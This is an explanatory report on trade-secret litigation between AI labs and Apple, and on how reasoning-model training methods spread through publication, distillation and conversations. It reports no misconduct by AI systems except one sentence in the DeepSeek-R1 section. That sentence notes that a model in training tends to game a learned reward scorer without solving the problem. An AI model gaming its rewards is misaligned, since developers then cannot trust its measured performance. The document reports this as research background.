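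Li had worked on the post-training of Grok 4, xAI's leading model in July 2025. Post-training is the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. This work included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good answers. xAI said OpenAI was behind in post-training and reinforcement learning and had targeted Li for that reason. According to xAI, OpenAI usually asks candidates to present a past project, and engineers' presentations cover technical details. xAI said specialists in both fields had listened to Li's presentation.

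The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* records that xAI said Li's slides covered its training recipes and checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model), the recipes that had given the best results, the sources of post-training problems, and faults xAI had found in its own training. If Li presented all this in detail, OpenAI's specialists could have learned a good deal in an hour, because they already trained similar models and would have known which questions to ask. Visits and telephone calls had been enough for most of the successful laser builders Collins studied.

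It is uncertain whether Li presented anything. OpenAI denied that the alleged presentation of 13 July took place and said discovery would prove this. Lin assumed for the purposes of the ruling that Li had given the presentation, but still dismissed the suit on 15 June.

She first rejected the argument that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets. Employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and xAI had no facts suggesting that OpenAI had asked about "proprietary methods". Engineers can often describe a technical project without revealing how their employer's version works. If the request alone were enough, she wrote, employers could be liable whenever they asked about someone's past work.

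xAI also argued that OpenAI's continued interest in Li after the presentation had encouraged him to steal. Lin replied that this could matter only if OpenAI knew, or should have known, that he had revealed trade secrets. She could not tell how detailed the presentation had been. xAI did not file the slides with its complaint, and it avoided saying that Li had shown them to anyone. It said one of its own engineers had confirmed that they contained trade secrets, but someone from another company might not have recognised them as secrets.

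The first slide was marked "confidential material". Lin reasoned that this could have warned OpenAI only if Li had shown the slide or read the words aloud. His listeners would also have had to understand that the words referred to xAI's information and not to the confidentiality agreement Li had signed with OpenAI about his recruitment. They would then have had to realise that the information was a trade secret and not just internal to the company. Lin saw an innocent explanation at each step, and xAI had no facts to rule it out. He contrasted the slides with a document in an earlier case, *Genentech v. JHL Biotech*, that bore Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only". The person who received that document had been told not to show it to others.

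Li's silence did not help xAI either. Even if the court inferred from it that he had shared secrets with OpenAI, that would not show that OpenAI knew they were secrets.

Lin gave a second reason for rejecting the claim that OpenAI had acquired secrets through the presentation. Drawing partly on *Silvaco*, she held that acquiring a secret under the DTSA requires active conduct, and that OpenAI had at most received one passively. Even if its engineers had known they were hearing xAI's secrets, listening alone would not have made OpenAI liable.

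Under this part of the ruling, a lab could interview thirty researchers from a competitor, hire five, and hear about the technical work of all thirty without becoming liable. It would become liable if it asked them for secrets, or if it later used information from the interviews that it knew, or had reason to know, was secret.

Careful candidates will keep to general points or published work. But they are also trying to impress experts, and a vague talk could lose them the job. A hiring lab could remove most of this pressure by asking candidates to present only public work or to solve a new problem in the interview, though Lin's ruling doesn't require it to.

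### The appeal and OpenAI's legal fees

Lin did not let xAI amend its complaint again because the company had already failed to fix the problems she identified in February. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 13 July that xAI had given notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

xAI may have a reasonable argument about passive receipt. In a 2010 case under Idaho's trade-secret law, the Ninth Circuit used a dictionary definition of "acquire" that includes simply coming into possession of something. Lin replied that the definition did not settle whether acquisition must be active. But winning this point would not be enough to revive the claim, because xAI would also have to persuade the appeals court that OpenAI had reason to know it was hearing trade secrets. That will be difficult without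 the slides in the complaint.

On the day xAI gave notice of its appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. The DTSA allows this if a company brings a claim in bad faith. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026), OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage its staff from leaving. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* notes that proving bad faith takes considerably more than winning the case.

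OpenAI has some evidence for its view. In October 2025 it complained that xAI had never sought an emergency order against it, despite claiming to be in imminent danger. It also said that before the suit its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI what information was missing, so they could look for it, and that xAI had not answered. xAI probably would have replied if its main concern had been getting its secrets back.

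However, xAI had obtained a restraining order against Li from the same judge over the same files, so its suspicions had some basis. Beck Reed Riden report that most courts that have considered the question require both a claim with no reasonable foundation and an improper motive for an award. Such awards are rare. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit overturned one involving a meritless claim because there was no evidence of an improper motive.

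Press and legal reports through late 2026 include no decision on the appeal or the fees. If the case against Li produces evidence that OpenAI used xAI's secrets, xAI could also ask Lin to reopen her judgment, but federal rules generally allow only a year for that.

### How to prove that a method shaped a model

Lin dismissed the suit before having to consider how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used its methods. In many industries the evidence is visible from outside. If a salesperson leaves with a customer list, the old employer may soon hear from its customers that a competitor is calling them. In a 2015 case, the software company Autodesk could point out that a competitor's program had the same odd behaviour and bugs as its own, which was hard to explain without copying.

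Outsiders can see very little of how a lab trained its model. They can test the model's answers, but many training methods could produce similar ones. A reinforcement-learning method leaves no bug that a user would recognise, and OpenAI does not release the weights of its main models. Sarah Tishler, who wrote Beck Reed Riden's analysis, calls this the "black box problem". She argues that it extends to the labs themselves, which cannot fully explain how their models work, and cites statements to that effect by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

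Those statements are about what happens inside a finished model, but a court would mostly need to know what the engineers did. Labs keep records of changes to their training code, the settings of each run and the results of their experiments. An expert who could compare these records with xAI's code would not need to understand the model's weights. The expert might find matching code, or a complicated method that appeared with its settings already tuned and no earlier experiments to explain them.

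Even with full access, it would be hard to work out how much the method was worth. The most direct test would be to train the model again without it and compare the results. At full scale, that could cost as much as the original run. Smaller runs would be cheaper, but the benefit of some methods changes as models grow. Advice that someone gave from memory might not appear in the records.

A plaintiff can get these records only in discovery, so it first needs some outside sign that the defendant used its trade secrets. The most promising precedent is *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars in the same federal district. WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying its source code and starting a competitor, AllRide. WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code, so it relied on how quickly AllRide had progressed.

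AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after one of the two men left WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The court agreed that implausibly fast development can be evidence of misappropriation and issued a preliminary injunction, which applies until a trial. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the car's roof, as WeRide did, whereas most competitors put it on the bumper or the rear-view mirror. The expert said this was consistent with using WeRide's code, which would work only with the radar in that position.

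The argument about speed worked against AllRide because the company was new and had no obvious way to progress so quickly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that such a start-up had a 1 per cent chance of building the system in ten weeks by itself, and a 50 per cent chance with stolen code. Its success would multiply the odds of theft by 50. A leading AI lab might have a 90 per cent chance of noticeably improving its model's reasoning in any ten weeks without a competitor's secrets, and a 95 per cent chance with them. An improvement would multiply the odds of theft by only about 1.06. Rapid progress can therefore be strong evidence of theft by a start-up but almost worthless as evidence against an established lab.

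OpenAI had released its first reasoning model about ten months before Li's supposed presentation, and it had its own experts in reinforcement learning. If its models improved in the autumn of 2025, that was to be expected. Its competitors' models were improving quickly too.

The argument could still work against a small lab that suddenly matched frontier models with little computing power and no earlier models of its own. Against an established lab, a plaintiff would need evidence closer to the position of AllRide's radar, such as an unusual design choice that makes sense only together with the plaintiff's other methods. Labs reveal few such details, and a plaintiff is most likely to notice one in a competitor that publishes its model weights.

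### Freedom to move, or evidence out of reach

The rulings protect researchers who want to change jobs. Tishler told Ars Technica that the February decision rested on the difference between hiring from a competitor and stealing its secrets, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*. If a few suspicious downloads by new staff were enough to draw their employer into years of litigation, labs would hesitate to hire from any competitor that sued often. Honest researchers at that competitor would then find it harder to leave, much as if they had signed a non-compete.

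The same rulings can leave a company with a genuine complaint unable to prove it. xAI's lawyers told Lin that they could not get evidence of OpenAI urging the theft until discovery, and Lin replied that they first needed facts suggesting it. This ordinary rule for federal lawsuits spares defendants expensive searches based on a guess. But it is harsher on AI labs than on companies that can buy a competitor's product and take it apart, because a lab has few ways to find such facts from outside.

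Both views are partly right, though the law did not cause all of xAI's difficulties in this case. xAI evidently had Li's slides, since one of its engineers had reviewed them, and it could have asked to file them under seal so that only the court and the parties could read them. It also had a separate suit against Li, in which Lin had allowed it to seek evidence from other people and companies, and her rulings did not prevent it from suing Fraiture. Suing individuals puts the pressure on engineers, who have much less money than OpenAI and, like Li, may also face a criminal investigation. Rulings that make hiring safer for labs may therefore lead more companies to sue the people who leave.

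Waymo could pursue Uber itself because a supplier's misdirected email gave it evidence from outside its own company. The AI equivalent might be a message from an interviewer asking for a competitor's training settings, or a former colleague willing to testify that a team had used them. If a researcher answers questions in an interview and the listeners adjust their next experiment, the former employer will probably never find such evidence, even if the answers saved the new lab months.

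## Apple's suit against OpenAI and OpenAI's countersuit

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit for good. The dispute concerns consumer hardware, such as circuit boards, batteries and metal finishes, and hardly involves methods for training models. It still matters to AI labs because it tests what a company must allege about a competitor's own conduct, as opposed to the conduct of the people the competitor hired. Apple alleges much more on this point than xAI, which alleged very little. OpenAI has since accused Apple of something similar over an employee who returned to Apple.

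### What Apple says OpenAI's staff did

OpenAI moved into hardware in 2025 by buying io Products, a start-up founded by former Apple executives, for about $6.5 billion. One of the founders, Tang Yew Tan, became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. He had spent 24 years at Apple and had been vice-president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. By July 2026 more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI, according to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026).

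In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, pointed out that California lets a company hire hundreds of a competitor's staff. He said OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. Apple therefore has to prove both that the employees took the documents and that OpenAI used them.

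Apple's most detailed claims about employees taking its material concern Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop and found in early February that a bug still let him into its file storage. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to a colleague who was still at Apple. Over the next few weeks, while working on OpenAI's hardware, he allegedly downloaded dozens of files. One was a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards, including which equipment can diagnose which faults.

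Apple says the colleague also kept Liu informed about its current projects until she joined OpenAI in April. He allegedly told her how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team" and which confidential material to study before her interview.

The claims against Tan mainly concern those interviews. Apple says he used its internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products. In the hours before one interview, a candidate took screenshots of files about a secret project, and Tan then asked about it. He and his team allegedly told candidates to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell", including batteries and circuit boards. In its instructions, OpenAI also asked candidates for slides, design files and prototypes, and asked them to explain how they chose components and dealt with suppliers. One candidate was surprised that people had brought parts, because he "didn't know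 we could take those from the office".

Apple also objects to the advice OpenAI gave recruits about leaving. It says Tan and his colleagues passed around an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", that describes the security checks on departing staff. They allegedly advised recruits not to name their new employer, since Apple might then remove them at once instead of letting them work their two weeks' notice. They also allegedly asked recruits to tell OpenAI "asap" if Apple wanted them to sign anything. A cautious lawyer might give some of this advice, but showing recruits a competitor's security procedures is much harder to explain innocently.

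Finally, Apple says OpenAI or io obtained its secrets through suppliers. One supplier performs a secret, multi-step metal-finishing process for Apple and has promised not to do the same work for anyone else. OpenAI or io allegedly got the supplier to use the process on their parts by leading it to believe Apple had agreed. Another supplier, which works on power and batteries, allegedly received questions that only someone from Apple would have known to ask.

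### OpenAI's reply

On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction. It would have barred the defendants from acquiring, using or disclosing the disputed information, according to The Next Web's *Apple asks a court to freeze OpenAI out of its trade secrets* (2026). Apple also said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

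OpenAI responded the same day with a public statement, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). OpenAI said it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It also published emails and messages that it said undermined Apple's account.

The emails concern a letter that Apple says OpenAI ignored in February. OpenAI replied that Apple's lawyer had confused two people's names and had thanked OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, for a phone call that never happened. The emails only partly support OpenAI. The lawyer explained the next day that the message about the call was meant for a former Apple employee, but referred to an earlier email and letter to Chang without calling them a mistake. The subject line of that earlier email was about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. OpenAI also says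 Apple wrote that it was "resolving any issues", but in the email this phrase describes the former employee's offer to cooperate.

The messages help OpenAI more. They show that Apple engineers kept asking Liu for help for six weeks after he left. One engineer copied files from Liu's account with his agreement, and asked him about past decisions and how one component powered another. Liu told the engineer which folder to look in and whom to ask. Another Apple employee on the thread called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed. The messages give Liu an innocent reason for discussing Apple's work, but no one in the published messages asks him to download dozens of files.

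They are also an unusually direct record of tacit knowledge. Apple still had Liu's files and its own circuit diagrams, but his former colleagues needed him to explain them. One joked that Liu should have written the details of a design choice beside it on the diagram, and Liu joked back that now "we never know why".

Two days after its statement, OpenAI asked Judge Edward Davila to dismiss the suit. iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two main arguments were that Apple had not identified specific secrets and had not plausibly alleged that anyone misappropriated them. According to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*, OpenAI also argued that Apple was struggling to keep its engineers and to keep up in AI. Apple answered that discovery would settle OpenAI's objections.

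At the end of August, OpenAI also opposed the injunction, blaming Apple's "sloppy procedures" for the dispute. Such procedures could matter legally if they showed that Apple had not taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. But reasonable steps need not be perfect, and Apple is unlikely to lose its protection over one previously unknown bug.

### The October agreement

Unlike xAI, Apple soon obtained discovery. On 13 October Davila ordered OpenAI to produce some documents quickly and let Apple question three individuals and representatives of OpenAI and io (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit*, 2026). Apple had accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, and Davila called its concerns about preserving some of it "well-taken" (Law360, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). Later that month he ordered OpenAI to reveal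 more about its recruitment practices and its employees' devices (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information, according to Mendes's *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (2026). Davila approved a written agreement two days later. The agreement, described in the Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), bars the defendants from accessing, using or disclosing Apple's confidential information and requires them to preserve evidence. They must also copy the devices and accounts that hold Apple's information so that Apple's expert can inspect them.

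The agreement made the injunction unnecessary, so Davila never ruled on whether OpenAI had taken or used any secrets. His remark is still a bad sign for OpenAI, because a judge who grants a preliminary injunction must think the plaintiff will probably win. But he may have been thinking mainly of Liu's downloads, in which case the remark is weak evidence of his view of OpenAI itself.

The agreement came 14 weeks after Apple sued and eight months after Liu allegedly found the bug. Its reported terms do not stop anyone from working on OpenAI's devices, whereas Lin's order had kept Xuechen Li out of generative AI altogether. Tan can keep using the skill he developed over 24 years at Apple. He is not allowed to use any secrets he remembers, but inspecting his laptop will not show whether he does.

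Davila also heard the motion to dismiss on 14 October and reserved his decision. The suit was still pending in late November, when Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gave the trial date as 19 July 2027.

### Files that may have gone back to Apple

On the day of that hearing, OpenAI told the court that it had lost secrets to Apple. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) describes the filing. An employee had joined OpenAI from Apple, stayed for six months and returned to Apple in the summer of 2026. OpenAI says he sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, some just after midnight on his last day, 2 June. The files allegedly included detailed images of an unreleased device, manufacturing data, supplier information, finish standards and coating reports.

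OpenAI discovered the copying about four months after the employee left, and only because Apple's suit prompted a forensic investigation. Google likewise discovered Levandowski's and Ding's copying only after something else prompted it to investigate.

Apple replied the same day. It said OpenAI had first raised the matter on the afternoon of Friday 9 October, and that Apple had begun searching at once. Apple said that by Monday it had found no confidential information from OpenAI and had asked for details so it could search again, but OpenAI went to court instead of answering. A weekend's search is weak evidence that Apple has no such information, particularly if the files are still in the employee's personal accounts.

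OpenAI countersued on 27 November in an 81-page filing with 12 counterclaims, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the employee may have joined the company to steal the documents. Apple denied using him to get OpenAI's information and called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

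OpenAI now has to show that the hiring company was itself at fault, which it said xAI had failed to do. Its best allegation is that the employee presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request (Hines, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*). If Apple asked for a talk on a competitor's unreleased products, it did much more than passively hear a secret. OpenAI's evidence that Apple used its secrets is weaker. In October it pointed to Apple's new smart-home accessories, but the employee had left only four months earlier, and hardware usually takes far longer than that to develop.

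In its countersuit, OpenAI also attacks how Apple treats departing staff. It describes "a trap" in which Apple encourages employees to use personal devices and accounts for work, makes it hard to separate work from personal material when they leave, and can then accuse almost any of them of theft. Apple told CBS News that its case is about deliberate theft, "not about inadvertent retention", Inquisitr reports.

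OpenAI, Liu and Tan say Apple's suit depends on unauthorised monitoring of messages like Liu's. Those messages give the claim some support. Liu's personal account stayed signed in on an Apple laptop for about a week after he left, and he warned a colleague that messages about his new job might appear there. If the claim is true, Apple may have broken the law in collecting the messages, even if they prove its allegations.

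### How Apple's claims differ from xAI's

The table compares what each company alleged. No court has decided whether Apple's allegations are true.

| Issue | xAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people hired | Eight | More than 400 |
| When the copying took place | Before either engineer could start at OpenAI | Partly while Liu was working at OpenAI |
| What OpenAI asked for in interviews | A presentation on past work | Slides, design files, prototypes and parts |
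| Whether OpenAI knew the information was secret | One slide said "confidential", but Li may not have shown it | Interviewers had worked at Apple and used its code names |
| Who at OpenAI took part | A recruiter who exchanged encrypted messages with two engineers | The chief hardware officer and other interviewers |
| Advice on leaving | None alleged; a finance executive refused to sign a certificate | Recruits received Apple's exit procedures and advice about signing |
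| Use of the secrets | Nothing identified in an OpenAI product | A supplier used Apple's metal finish for OpenAI |

The number of people hired adds nothing to Apple's legal case, for the reason Lemley gives. The date of Liu's downloads matters much more. Lin had held that OpenAI was not responsible for what engineers copied before they started work there. Liu was already an OpenAI employee when he downloaded the files, so OpenAI could be liable if he used them at least partly for its benefit. Apple says he did, but it has not named a component or design decision that came from the files.

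The interviews address another gap in xAI's case. Lin considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work, which covers OpenAI's request for slides about a project but not a request for a competitor's prototypes. Having worked at Apple under the same kind of confidentiality agreement as the candidates, Tan would also have known that the products behind the code names were secret.

Apple does not say which parts candidates actually brought, or whether any came from an unreleased product. This matters because a battery from an iPhone already on sale is no secret. Anyone can buy the phone and take it apart. Tan may have wanted the parts as something to discuss with the candidates.

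The metal finish is probably Apple's best evidence against OpenAI itself. It involves a named type of process, a supplier who could testify, and a finished part that OpenAI received. Otherwise, Apple's claims against OpenAI as a whole are broader and less detailed than those against Liu and Tan, as Forlini (2026) observes in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*. Davila can also disagree with Lin, since one trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

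Even so, Apple has answered most of the objections that defeated xAI, largely because messages remained on laptops Apple owned. xAI could not read the recruiter's messages on Signal. A plaintiff's chances may therefore depend more on whether the recruits were careless with their messages than on how badly the hiring company behaved.

### Why hardware secrets are easier to trace

Misuse of secrets like Apple's is also easier to prove in court than misuse of a lab's training methods. An expert can compare the exact dimensions in a technical drawing with those of a competitor's part. A court can question the companies on a supplier list. A laboratory can examine a product's metal finish for signs of how someone made it. If OpenAI's first device had the same unusual finish as an Apple product, Apple could buy one and test it.

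Suppliers are especially useful sources of evidence because they are outsiders who keep their own records. To have a part made, OpenAI must send a supplier a specification, and the supplier can later say what OpenAI asked for and when. The email misdirected to Waymo came from such a supplier. By contrast, a lab can change the order of its training stages without telling anyone outside.

Some of the know-how Apple claims as secret is as hard to define as an AI researcher's. Its list includes approaches its engineers tested and rejected, methods of weighing cost against reliability, and knowledge of how its designs, factories and suppliers work together. OpenAI's objection that Apple has not identified its secrets is strongest for this kind of knowledge. An engineer who remembers that a coating cracked can steer a new team away from it and leave no more evidence than an AI researcher would.

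Hardware is in one respect harder to protect than a training recipe. Once a product is on sale, competitors can lawfully take it apart and learn much of its design, though not always how it was made. They can learn very little about a training recipe from a released model, so the recipe can stay secret for longer.

Outsiders could help to trace some of AI labs' secrets. Labs buy training data from companies that may also work for their competitors, and they depend on other firms to build their data centres. If a former employee asked a data supplier to repeat a job it had done for their old lab, the supplier would have a record of both orders. There would be no such record if a researcher passed on a training method from memory.

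## Reasoning models: how fast a training method spreads by other routes

Rival labs can also learn a method without hiring anyone who knows it. Four competitors released models comparable to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, less than six months after its release. OpenAI had withheld the training recipe, and there is no public evidence that a departing employee passed it on.

### From o1 to its competitors

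OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes how OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The results kept improving with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not reveal which problems, rewards or algorithm it had used. It also showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly for "competitive advantage".

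The table shows the number of days between that release and each competitor's. The dates come from announcements by DeepSeek (2024), xAI (*Grok 3 Beta*, 2025) and Anthropic (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025), except Google's, which comes from SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024).

| Lab | Model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
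|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (Think) | 19 February 2025 | 160 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

On average, the four labs' first reasoning models came 123 days after o1-preview, or about four months.

The earliest rival reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, only partly matched OpenAI's. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, it solved 52.5 per cent of the problems on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, against 44.6 per cent for o1-preview, but it did worse on science questions and real-world coding. The full o1 solved 74 per cent, a score OpenAI had already published in September. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives both the full o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet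 141 points on an index of many tests, and R1 139. By that measure, competitors needed four to five and a half months to match what OpenAI had in September 2024.

Release dates are a rough guide to when a lab mastered the method. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models only every few weeks or months, so progress looks jumpier than it is. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems, and later press reports linked it to o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI was working on the method at least ten months before o1's release let competitors see what it achieved.

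These four labs are also the ones that succeeded quickly. Meta still had no reasoning model in April 2025, despite its large supply of chips. A lab that lacks the people or organisation to use a method can fail to adopt it even when it is available to everyone.

### How the training works

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on people's judgements of which answers were better. The newer method uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical solutions or programming tasks with automatic tests.

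DeepSeek explained its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper it published in January 2025 and later expanded for the journal Nature. It began with an ordinary language model and had it answer each question 16 times. A program gave a reward for each correct final answer, and another for putting the reasoning in the right place. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the other 15:

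advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. It limits how far the model can move in each update. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, which is one reason the difficulty of the questions matters.

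DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Nobody had taught the model how to reason, but it began to write longer answers, check its own work and try alternatives.

The paper also gives many details that labs usually keep private, including the learning rate, the maximum answer length and the order of the later training stages. DeepSeek even reported some negative results. It avoided using a second AI model to score the reasoning problems, because the model in training tends to find ways to score highly without solving the problem. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning easier to read but slightly worse. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for Nature, as saying that the company "basically showed its hand".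 DeepSeek also released the model's weights, but not the full set of training questions.

### Publication, independent work and knowing that it works

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models in one way or another (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). But DeepSeek's paper on R1 came too late to explain the first competing models. Google had released its model a month before it. xAI and Anthropic released theirs 30 and 35 days after it, which left little time to start from scratch, although they may have used the paper to improve training runs already in progress.

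Competitors had probably been working on similar methods before o1 appeared, which makes the 69-day gap much less surprising. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says every major lab was publishing research by mid-2024 on giving models more computing power when they answer. It also sees early signs of OpenAI's direction in a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps and in the hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker-playing AI. In early 2024, months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the algorithm it later used for R1.

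Seeing o1 work would still have helped, much as knowing that a bomb was possible helped later nuclear weapons programmes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had done it. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

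Catching up can also take less computing power than going first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much for R1 as OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative.

### Copying a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to another lab's strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model can gain some of the strong model's ability this way, even if the developer doesn't know how the other lab trained it. OpenAI made this harder by showing only summaries of o1's reasoning, but competitors could still collect o1's final answers.

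DeepSeek may have benefited from OpenAI's models in this way. Scientific American mentions reports from January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek says it trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and did not deliberately include such answers in the final phase of that training. Distillation is unlikely to fully explain R1, because the reinforcement learning described in the paper rewards correct answers and does not depend on imitating another model's reasoning.

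Elon Musk confirmed in April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had used distillation. xAI had sued OpenAI over trade secrets seven months earlier. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk replied that AI companies generally did this. When the lawyer took that as a yes, Musk answered, "Partly." The exchange does not show which models xAI used or when, so it is not evidence that Grok 3 learned to reason from o1.

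American labs have made similar accusations against Chinese developers. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. The accusers compete with these companies, and outsiders cannot easily check how much the copying helped.

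Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to frontier models with several times less computing power, but does not fully make up for having a tenth as much. Smaller distilled models lose some ability. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent. Distillation gives a competitor some of the results of a training recipe without most of the recipe, and a lab that wants a model to reason well on many kinds of task probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

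### Conversations between researchers

Researchers at different labs also talk to each other. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how AI methods leak. Participants said that even some of the most important ideas were simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Nobody can say how much such conversations contributed to the spread of reasoning models.

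Staff moves are hard to rule out too. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led much of its work on reinforcement learning, joined Anthropic in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. Yet Anthropic was the last of the four to release a reasoning model. DeepSeek, which has no known recruits from OpenAI, was the first, which shows that a lab could build one quickly without them. Anthropic's later release does not show that recruits are useless, because Schulman said he was moving to work on alignment, and Anthropic says it put less emphasis on competition mathematics and programming than on practical business tasks.

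### How long other secrets last

Reasoning was an unusually visible advance, since anyone who used o1 could see that it thought before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. They contrast it with subtle training tricks that leave no obvious sign in the finished model. They think some insights give a lab an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

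Research on algorithmic progress gives some idea of what a temporary advantage is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a lab six months ahead of everyone else in all its methods would need about 40 per cent less computing power for the same result. A single secret would normally save much less.

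Those gains were very unevenly spread, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most improvements had cut the computing power needed by less than half, and all those tested had together cut it by less than a factor of ten. By extrapolating from further experiments, they attributed 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was DeepMind's 2022 correction to the scaling laws.

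The benefit of both changes grew with the amount of computing power. The older network needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. A secret method may help a lab with a huge cluster far more than it helps a start-up. It may also look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a researcher who has seen it work at full scale knows something that a rival cannot check without a lot of computing power.

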